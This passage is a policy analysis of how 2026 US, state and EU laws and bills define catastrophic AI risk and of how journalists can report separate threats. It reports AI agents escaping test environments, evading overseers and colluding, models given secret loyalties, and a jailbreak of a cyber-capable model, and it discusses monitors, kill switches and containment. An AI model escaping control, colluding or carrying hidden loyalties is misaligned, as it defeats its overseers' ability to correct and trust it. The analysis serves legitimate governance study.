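Some people go further and claim that AI under human control may be as deadly to ordinary people as AI out of control. A system that kills on command doesn't have to outwit its makers or develop its own goals, so it may be easier to build than the rogue superintelligence that most warnings describe. Rulers have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but the owners of such a system would not. On this view, the public has accepted a bad bargain. People tolerate some risk of misalignment because they expect to share the benefits if all goes well, but a technology that works as designed might kill them too.

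This is a good argument against the idea that solving alignment would be enough, but it doesn't establish that the two dangers are equal. A misaligned system that was indifferent to people might kill them for the resources they live on. Human rulers can be indifferent too, but many would have family, allies or supporters among the population, and some would not want to kill anyone. Rulers might also neglect most people rather than attack them, which could cause great suffering without extinction.

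Another reply is that misuse can threaten everyone only when AI is extremely powerful, and by then misaligned agents would be dangerous too. Misuse becomes the main problem if alignment proves easy, but if alignment proves hard, preventing misuse won't protect anyone from misaligned systems. A government has to prepare for both because it doesn't know which it will face. The claim also changes what "keeping AI under human control" should mean in a policy, since a single state project could achieve that aim and still leave most humans with no control.

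### The case for a common label

Some measures address several threats at once, which is the best reason for campaigning under one broad warning. Independent testers can check a model for several dangers during the same testing period, using the same access. Good security for a model's weights keeps them from terrorists and foreign intelligence services, makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere, and can stop an insider from tampering with the model. Slower development gives more time to almost everyone preparing a defence.

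Compulsory incident reporting could also help against both misalignment and misuse. After the agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use their models internally. Investigators with those powers could discover an agent that had evaded its overseers or an executive who had secretly altered an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that catastrophic misalignment is likely, also want compulsory incident reporting.

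A broad coalition may also be the only way to pass such measures. In a legislature of 100 members, 20 might fear bioweapons, another 20 misaligned agents and another 20 a seizure of power. A separate bill on each danger might win only 20 votes. A single bill on independent testing could win 60, provided each group believed that the testers would look for the danger it feared. The bill would probably fail if its sponsor insisted on settling which danger was the most serious.

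But members of a broad coalition may agree on a general measure and disagree about its details. Tests take money and time, so somebody has to choose which to run first, and a standard that covers only pathogens gives the other 40 members nothing. Agreement on the measures doesn't guarantee action either. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2026 that people on both sides of their dispute support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and that the federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of them. Officials might also use a general power over AI for a purpose that no one in the coalition had in mind when approving it.

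Barring all outsiders from an AI project helps protect its model weights from theft, but it also keeps auditors out. Protecting the weights does not require secrecy about the project's rules, its staff's right to report wrongdoing, or who gives the orders.

### Export controls and early access in 2026

The United States government gained a general power of this kind over the most advanced models in 2026, largely without Congress. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered" models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners.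 The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Cyberattacks are a form of misuse, but they are not one of the four threats. A model that was poor or mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or had a secret loyalty to its maker.

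Opinions differed at first on whether the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory. Another analysis on Just Security, a national security law website, noted on 8 June that a compulsory scheme would need a new law or authority under an existing one. Four days later, the Commerce Department turned to existing export control law.

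Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter from the department requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Mythos or Fable, a model it offered to the general public. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

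The government's legal grounds were the need to protect technologies essential to national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown says that what the public knew about the models' offensive abilities gives the second concern a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

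Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

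The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two further explanations. Some people thought the government was reacting to Anthropic sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the letter as part of an ongoing dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on the Pentagon's use of its models. If that dispute was the real cause, officials did not act because of the danger they cited. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence the officials relied on.

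Anthropic's precautions also involved one of the trade-offs above. To detect and study jailbreaks, it had begun to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted carried "real costs" for its relations with them. This is a limited form of monitoring, but it would become more dangerous if officials who control the company's right to sell its model could also demand the records.

The government relaxed its controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July. OpenAI received approval for a general release a week later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration finished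 its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In early November it declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Critics with very different politics reached similar conclusions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than formal licensing, because a company has no clear decision to challenge. The left-leaning Center for American Progress described how an administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election, or block a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It also feared secret demands about what models may say. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*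 that secrecy favours the large firms that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom had not seen them.

These abuses are hypothetical, since none of the critics showed that officials had favoured a party or dictated a model's answers. They did show that officials could influence who gets a powerful model, and when, under rules the public can't read. That alone is a reason to worry about power concentration. Some checks remained, however. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the letter, and senators demanded information about the framework.

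The new power offers less protection against the other threats than it appears to. It could keep a model with dangerous biological knowledge off the market, if someone tested for that knowledge. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers have released them, and a source told the outlet that China "doesn't care" about pleasing Washington. An attacker could use a Chinese model instead.

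The letter was even less suited to the threat of misaligned agents. Anthropic's customers lost access in June, but its American employees could still use both models inside the company, where an agent might do harm before any release. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The letter also did not protect anyone from a government that uses AI against its own citizens, because it left American agencies free to use the models. It met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention because it acted mainly on anticipated harm, restricted a toolmaker rather than an attacker, and bypassed Congress.

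Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want the government to have some power to restrict AI models. Anthropic supports a right to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn them. Such a law could be stronger than the voluntary framework and still give officials less freedom to abuse their power. It would also have to state what kind of danger justifies blocking a model, so that a company could argue in court that its model presents no such danger.

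## How laws and bills divide catastrophic risk into named parts

A legislature that lets officials block an AI model, or fine the company that made it, has to define the danger that justifies this. Extinction makes a poor legal definition because developers can't test for it and no one could sue after it happened. California, New York and the European Union have each divided the danger into a short list of things a model might do or help someone do, and extinction does not appear on any of the lists.

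Lawmakers who hear a general warning tend to write fairly specific law. Their lists of threats all include help with biological weapons and some form of loss of control, but they rarely include power concentration or authoritarian manipulation, and then only in part.

### California and New York

The first detailed attempt was the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which passed in August 2024. One of the bill's official co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 22-word statement on extinction. The statement had named no causes, but the bill did. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it covered four kinds of "critical harm":

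- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is close to a legal definition of uplift. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a web page by the bill's supporters, described the bill's purpose in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that AI systems commit on their own.

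ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* explains that a California bill would have barred developers from releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

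The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) turned those recommendations into law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and its definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

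- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must both meet the casualty threshold and involve one of the three kinds of conduct, which is easy to miss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four items joined by "or", which would make a model that escaped control a catastrophic risk even if it could do no further harm.

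SB 53 is more precise than SB 1047 but covers less. It sets a numerical threshold for casualties and explicitly includes loss of control. But it has no equivalent of SB 1047's "other grave harms", and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has evaded control. SB 1047 would also have covered a model that gave a human hacker precise instructions for attacking a power grid.

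New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law instead uses "catastrophic risk", with California's thresholds and categories. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' definitions the same. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since enacted its own law on advanced AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

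### The European list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" more broadly than any American law. The term covers large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. This gives developers little idea of what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more guidance by naming four "specified systemic risks". The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

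The first specified risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The other three are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, for example through deception or personalised messages.

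The definition of harmful manipulation covers much of what a government would do to steer opinion, but it applies equally to a company or a foreign intelligence service. It doesn't cover surveillance or the suppression of opposition. Other parts of the Act address some of this, for instance by banning social scoring and restricting police use of live facial recognition. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents could try to claim that exemption.

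The Code also directs developers to look for other systemic risks and lists examples, including concentration of power and threats to privacy and democratic processes. It is unusual in mentioning power concentration. But the developer decides whether that risk is serious enough to analyse further, and a company may be a poor judge of whether it has too much power.

### Which threats the definitions reach

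The table sorts the texts by how they treat each threat. "By interpretation" means that a text doesn't name the threat, but a court or regulator could apply its words to it. The last two rows are federal bills that Congress has not passed.

| Text | Bioweapon uplift | Misaligned agents | Power concentration | Authoritarian manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Named | Named, as autonomous crime | By interpretation, as another grave harm | By interpretation, but doubtful |
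| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Named | Named | By interpretation, in a few cases | Missing |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named | An example to consider | Partly named |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Named | Named | By interpretation, in a few cases | Missing |
| Sanders's proposed ban | Covered if the system is a superintelligence | Covered if the system is a superintelligence | Covered if the system is a superintelligence | Covered if the system is a superintelligence |

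The American laws usually leave out power concentration and authoritarian manipulation. Their thresholds alone exclude many cases. Suppose a general replaces loyal soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, and the government surrenders without a fight. Even if the coup permanently ends democracy, it falls below SB 53's threshold because nobody dies and no property is damaged.

If the coup killed more than 50 people, one reading of the law would cover it. A military system secretly loyal to its developer would have evaded its user's control, though not its developer's, and under the definition evading either is enough. But if the general plotting the coup is also the user, the system has obeyed its user throughout. The clause on autonomous crime would not apply either, because the general supervised every step.

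The requirement of a single incident makes authoritarian manipulation even harder to cover. A government may read private messages and discourage protest for years without ever injuring 50 people at once. The same requirement leaves out gradual disempowerment. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, as a California Assembly committee noted in its analysis. California has a respectable reason for this exemption, since it can't regulate federal agencies as it regulates companies. But a government that uses AI to stay in power can often change the law first to make its conduct lawful.

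Existing law already addresses both threats to some extent. Coups are crimes, and American courts limit searches and surveillance whether or not the police use AI. The gaps still matter because the new laws determine what developers test for and report. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, so it has to consider pathogens and runaway agents, but the definition doesn't require it to check whether someone has given a model a secret loyalty.

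Even a law that names bioweapons as a threat leaves questions of interpretation. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from another source. Chin found that the concern in 2025 was that AI made steps on known routes easier. A developer could argue that each of its model's answers was already in a textbook. A regulator could reply that the model helped by choosing the right pages, putting them in order and correcting the user's mistakes, which no textbook does.

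### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, borrows most of California's definition. It keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, and the exclusion of lawful federal activity. That exclusion is harder to defend in a federal bill because Congress, unlike California, can set rules for federal agencies.

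The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so it covers a person who uses AI to build one. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". The new wording could be broader, since a model might give a novice useful private coaching without reaching an expert's level, or narrower, if a court decided that anything a library holds is publicly available.

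The bill defines incidents more broadly than risks. A "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights or modification of them. In New York, loss of control is an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The escape of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026, for example, hurt nobody physically. It would probably have been an incident under the federal bill because the company lost control, but a New York regulator would probably have to show that a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

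The clause on modified weights also comes closer than any other part of the bill to addressing secret loyalties. It would cover an engineer who altered a model without permission, but it might not cover a chief executive who ordered the same change, because the chief executive is entitled to authorise modifications.

After dividing the danger into parts, the bill combines them again. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would have to consider the probability and size of each benefit and risk. This total has the same weakness as a p(doom). In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to cause an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is an expected loss of 0.1 lives. It also has a 1 in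 10 million chance of leading to the death of all 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 800. The assessor's guess about extinction, which no test can check, would then count for 8,000 times as much as the danger that tests can measure. The bill gives some protection against this, because a risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count, and a chance of one in ten million may be too small.

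The FRONTIER Act would be enforced more strictly than California's transparency rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

Another bill from the same week covers much less. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It is built around this remedy rather than a list of harms. The remedy suits misaligned agents, and it would also help against a terrorist who reached the model through the company's own servers.

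### The proposals of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require audits for secret loyalties.

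The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test it. As with any licence, the protection would depend on the conditions, and officials would gain leverage over developers.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with what Coxon and Hubinger feared. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would also address a structural risk, since it would bind all the companies in the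 race.

The draft is less useful against people who misuse their control of AI agents. A chief executive who personally directed every agent would provide plenty of human oversight, even while misusing them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation. But if an agent carries out its owner's plan, its actions are intended, and the victim would have to rely on other laws. Another problem is that most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

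### A ban on a capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of AI sets safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

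The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The second part concerns what a system could do, regardless of anyone's intent. It would apply to a misaligned system, one that obeys a dictator and one that helps a terrorist kill everyone, so nobody has to settle which is most likely. The word "disempowerment" extends the ban to systems that could disempower people without killing them, which the word "extinction" would not do.

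The sponsors presented the bill in equally broad terms. TechSpot reports that their announcement opened with the aim of stopping AI oligarchs from building machines that humans cannot control. That phrase can appeal both to people who fear billionaires and to people who fear machines. But these fears involve different outcomes, because oligarchs would have to control the machines to rule the world with them.

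This ban, like the one the Statement on Superintelligence called for, would not cover harms that weaker systems can cause, although the new department's safety rules might. The first part of the definition, however, could include too much. AI already beats people at some cognitive tasks, such as solving certain long-standing problems in mathematics, so the law would have to specify which abilities count and whether a system must exceed an average person or the best expert.

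A prosecutor would also have trouble proving the second part, that a system could destroy humanity. Experts would have to infer this from weaker evidence, such as the system's performance in simulated attacks, and a company whose staff faced long prison sentences would have every reason to dispute the inference. SB 53's crude thresholds are easier to apply because a court can count casualties and estimate damage.

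### Whether the warnings led to the bills

The order of events alone does not show that the warnings of September 2026 led to the bills that followed. Better evidence is the reasons sponsors gave, whether a proposal existed before the warnings, and whether its text changed afterwards.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old line by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own greatest worry. Altman hadn't said in that line how humanity might end, and Blumenthal supplied a cause from his own concerns.

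The findings clauses of the Californian bills, in which legislators gave their reasons, are more exact. Those in SB 1047 mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. Those in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Neither set of findings relies on extinction. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives no reasons and goes straight from its title to its definitions.

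Opponents of SB 1047 used its association with extinction against it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Her description fits the reputation of the bill's supporters better than its text, which dealt with attacks and crimes far short of extinction. Newsom also spoke publicly about the difference between demonstrable and hypothetical risks shortly before his veto, but in his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Technology companies also opposed the bill heavily, and nobody can tell from the outcome how much each argument contributed.

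Coxon's resignation can't have led to the FRONTIER Act, because the sponsors introduced the bill about seven weeks earlier. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan at the time, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". That incident probably didn't inspire the bill either, because the sponsors had already rewritten an earlier version. According to another release from Trahan's office, they did so after Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to how many state laws the draft would override.

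The attack on Hugging Face led to a proposed change in the text of the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new containment language in August, before the extinction warnings. This is one of the clearest cases of documented influence, and it came from an event with a known cause.

The best evidence that the warnings themselves had an influence is a letter of 16 September, in which ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) says the push followed the attacks on Hugging Face and "subsequent warnings" from people at AI companies about societal and existential risks. By the members' own account, then, the warnings played a part in the timing. But the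 passages of the letter quoted in the release describe recent incidents as warning shots and refer to critical infrastructure and the financial system. The members asked for votes on bills that already existed.

Three days earlier, Schiff had drawn on both kinds of evidence in an essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He began with that week's warnings and wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind for years. He described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as "science fiction come to life". Critics compare such warnings to science fiction to dismiss them, but Schiff used the comparison as a reason to take them seriously, because something resembling the fiction had happened.

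The essay also called for independent monitors inside AI companies, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later. The timing is reasonable evidence that the warnings added urgency, but weaker evidence that they produced the bill, since he was already working on AI legislation. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act explained their bill in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer cited both recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, spoke of clear rules and outside checks and did not mention catastrophe.

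The Sanders bill is the proposal most closely linked to talk of extinction. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, and Cappelletti quotes one from Google DeepMind who said the present course would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Within days of Coxon's post, Axios reported that Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But the bill is not the proposal closest to becoming law. Cappelletti gives it poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

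### The case that merging helped

The strongest case for the broad warning is that it drew attention to the subject and left the details to people whose job is to write them. Legislators needed a reason to spend time on AI. They did not need Hubinger to separate bioweapons from misaligned agents, because California had done so in 2025. Hashim and colleagues observe that vague statements by politicians turned into detailed bills within a few months, and that the new proposals no longer override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's limits on self-improvement also address the danger the September warnings were about.

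That last example supports merging less than it seems to. Coxon and Hubinger had both written about self-improving AI, and legislators who read their posts or spoke to researchers could learn what the two feared. If the warnings shaped that part of the draft, it was probably through the detail that many headlines left out. The bolder bills also have other explanations. The summer's incidents would have strengthened them anyway, and Democrats, who wrote most of them, will control Congress from January.

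### The case that merging hurt

The strongest argument against the broad warning is that the legal definitions leave out some of the threats it covered. "AI could kill us all" suggests a sudden event that kills many people, and American lawmakers have defined catastrophic risk in similar terms, though with fewer deaths. A permanent dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence doesn't fit those definitions. On this account, the warning brought all four threats to lawmakers' attention under one name, but only the two that resemble sudden, deadly events made it into the statutes. People who feared the other two supported the warning but got little from the resulting laws.

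But the same pattern could have arisen without talk of extinction. Legislators are used to counting deaths and damage, and courts can apply thresholds based on them. American lawmakers are also wary of regulating political speech, and any government has reason to exempt itself. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, yet the Code of Practice that followed includes harmful manipulation and lists concentration of power as an example of a risk. Lawmakers can evidently include those threats even after a broad warning, though the warning may have made the omission easier for Americans to overlook.

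Talk of extinction may also delay legislation, and SB 1047 is the best example. Critics could present a bill about weapons and cyberattacks as one about far-fetched dangers partly because its backers were known for warning of extinction. If that helped defeat the bill, it also helped deprive California of a rule against releasing models with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The law that replaced the bill a year later mostly requires disclosure. The governor's stated objection, however, was to the bill's focus on size and cost, and he might also have vetoed a bill with the same focus but less alarming supporters.

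## How journalists and researchers can report the threats separately

Lawmakers had to name particular dangers before they could write rules about them. Journalists and researchers can do the same in a few sentences if they answer seven questions about the risk they are describing:

1. Who acts? It could be a terrorist, a general, a government, a company, or an AI system that nobody is directing.
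2. What does the AI system do? It might explain laboratory steps, copy itself to other computers or sort through private messages.
3. How does the harm spread from the first act to a large number of people?
4. How bad could it be? The answer should say how many people would die, or what the survivors would lose and whether they could get it back.
5. Over what period could it happen?
6. How sure is the speaker, and on what evidence?
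7. What would reduce the risk, and who would have to do it?

The first question is the most useful for telling the threats apart. It is hardest to answer when the harm comes from competition, and a reporter can then ask whose restraint would have made a difference.

Answering the sixth question takes more than a probability. An engineer who has watched a thousand pumps can be very sure that 10 per cent of them fail each year, whereas a researcher might say "10 per cent" about extinction because she has little idea what will happen and doesn't want to say zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that a single extinction probability is informative when its period, evidence, definition of the outcome and assumptions about how people deploy AI are clear.

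Speakers often leave some of the questions unanswered. A reporter can ask the speaker those questions or write that the speaker did not address them, which is also useful for readers to know.

### One vague headline and four precise ones

The table shows how a journalist might rewrite an invented headline, "AI could wipe out humanity, expert warns", for each of the four threats. The rewrites are illustrations, and their speakers and estimates are also invented.

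| What the expert meant | Headline | Opening of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon uplift | Terrorists could use AI to make a pandemic virus, biologist warns | A biologist sees a 3 per cent chance that by 2036 someone will use AI to help make a virus that kills at least a million people. It could cross borders before doctors recognised it. Her figure is a judgement, based partly on trials with novices. She wants suppliers to screen every order for synthetic DNA. |
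| Misaligned agents | AI that nobody can switch off could kill everyone, researcher warns | An AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance that by 2036 AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them, copy themselves beyond their developers' reach and kill everyone. He calls the figure a guess and cannot say how the last step would happen. He wants developers to prove they can shut a system down before they use it. |
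| Power concentration | AI could help a few people seize power for good, scholar warns | A political scientist sees a 4 per cent chance that by 2040 a small group will take over a major country by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the group. Most people would survive but could not remove their rulers. She has little confidence in the figure because no such coup has happened. She wants independent audits for secret loyalties. |
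| Authoritarian manipulation | Governments could use AI to end all opposition, historian warns | A historian thinks it more likely than not that by 2036 at least one major government will use AI to read most private messages and find protest organisers before they can act. Others would then stop criticising the government out of fear. He is fairly confident, because the surveillance tools already exist. He wants courts to approve each use. |

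Only the second expert expects what the original headline describes. Most people survive in the political scientist's and the historian's scenarios, so "wipe out humanity" would be false for both. The journalist therefore has to find out which outcome the expert meant. If an expert fears two of these outcomes, each needs a separate estimate.

### National risk registers

Some governments already list dangers separately. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal government assessment. It covers 95 risks, including floods, power cuts, pandemics and attacks on satellites, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

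The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains how officials scored the risks for the 2023 edition. The department responsible for a risk wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discarding highly unlikely ones. It then estimated the chance of that scenario happening at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for attacks. For attacks, officials weighed the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Officials also scored each scenario's harm in seven areas, such as human welfare and essential services, and combined these into one impact score. Outside experts challenged the assessments, and officials attached a confidence rating to the scores.

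Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises a 2026 entry in which an attacker plants destructive software in a water company's control systems. The company loses control of them, and recovery takes several months. The entry gives this a 5 to 25 per cent chance, with up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. These details cover most of the seven questions. Numbers are safer than adjectives because the same range can carry different labels. Infosecurity Magazine gives the label for 5 to 25 per cent as "highly unlikely", while the official guide calls that range "High" when it discusses a pandemic.

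This method would suit bioweapon uplift fairly well. AI raises an attacker's capability without changing the intent, so officials could adjust their existing assessments of biological attacks. For misaligned agents, they could replace intent with how often a system pursues unintended goals in tests, and replace vulnerability with how much access the system has and how well it is monitored. Power concentration and authoritarian manipulation would be harder to assess, partly because a government is unlikely to list itself as a hazard.

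Extinction would fit badly on the impact scale because the highest score is 5, which a severe pandemic already receives. A disaster that killed everyone would score the same as one from which the country recovered.

The British government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage gradually over many years. It assesses 26 such risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which uses scenarios because the government found the usual probability scores less effective for slow, systemic problems. The entry on AI mentions bioweapons, disinformation and the growing power of technology companies, but not loss of control. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that another department's AI risk register already did. Asked how that department defined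 loss of control, Kanishka Narayan, one of its ministers, described the government's research on the subject but gave no definition, though officials need to agree on one before they can estimate the likelihood consistently.

A public register for AI alone would have a precedent in the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health threats. The greater difficulty is that officials have no record of past AI takeovers to study, as they do for floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why methods from other industries transfer poorly. A landmark American study of nuclear reactors in 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail, but a general-purpose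 AI system works in so many settings that nobody can write a complete list.

Jackson and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to trace the steps from an AI system to a harm, estimate the risk in broad bands and write down every assumption. A forecaster might then give "1 to 5 per cent" rather than "3.2 per cent". The band would still rest on judgement, but readers could see which assumption they disagreed with. A register for AI should also show how far apart the experts were, since an average can hide two opposed groups.

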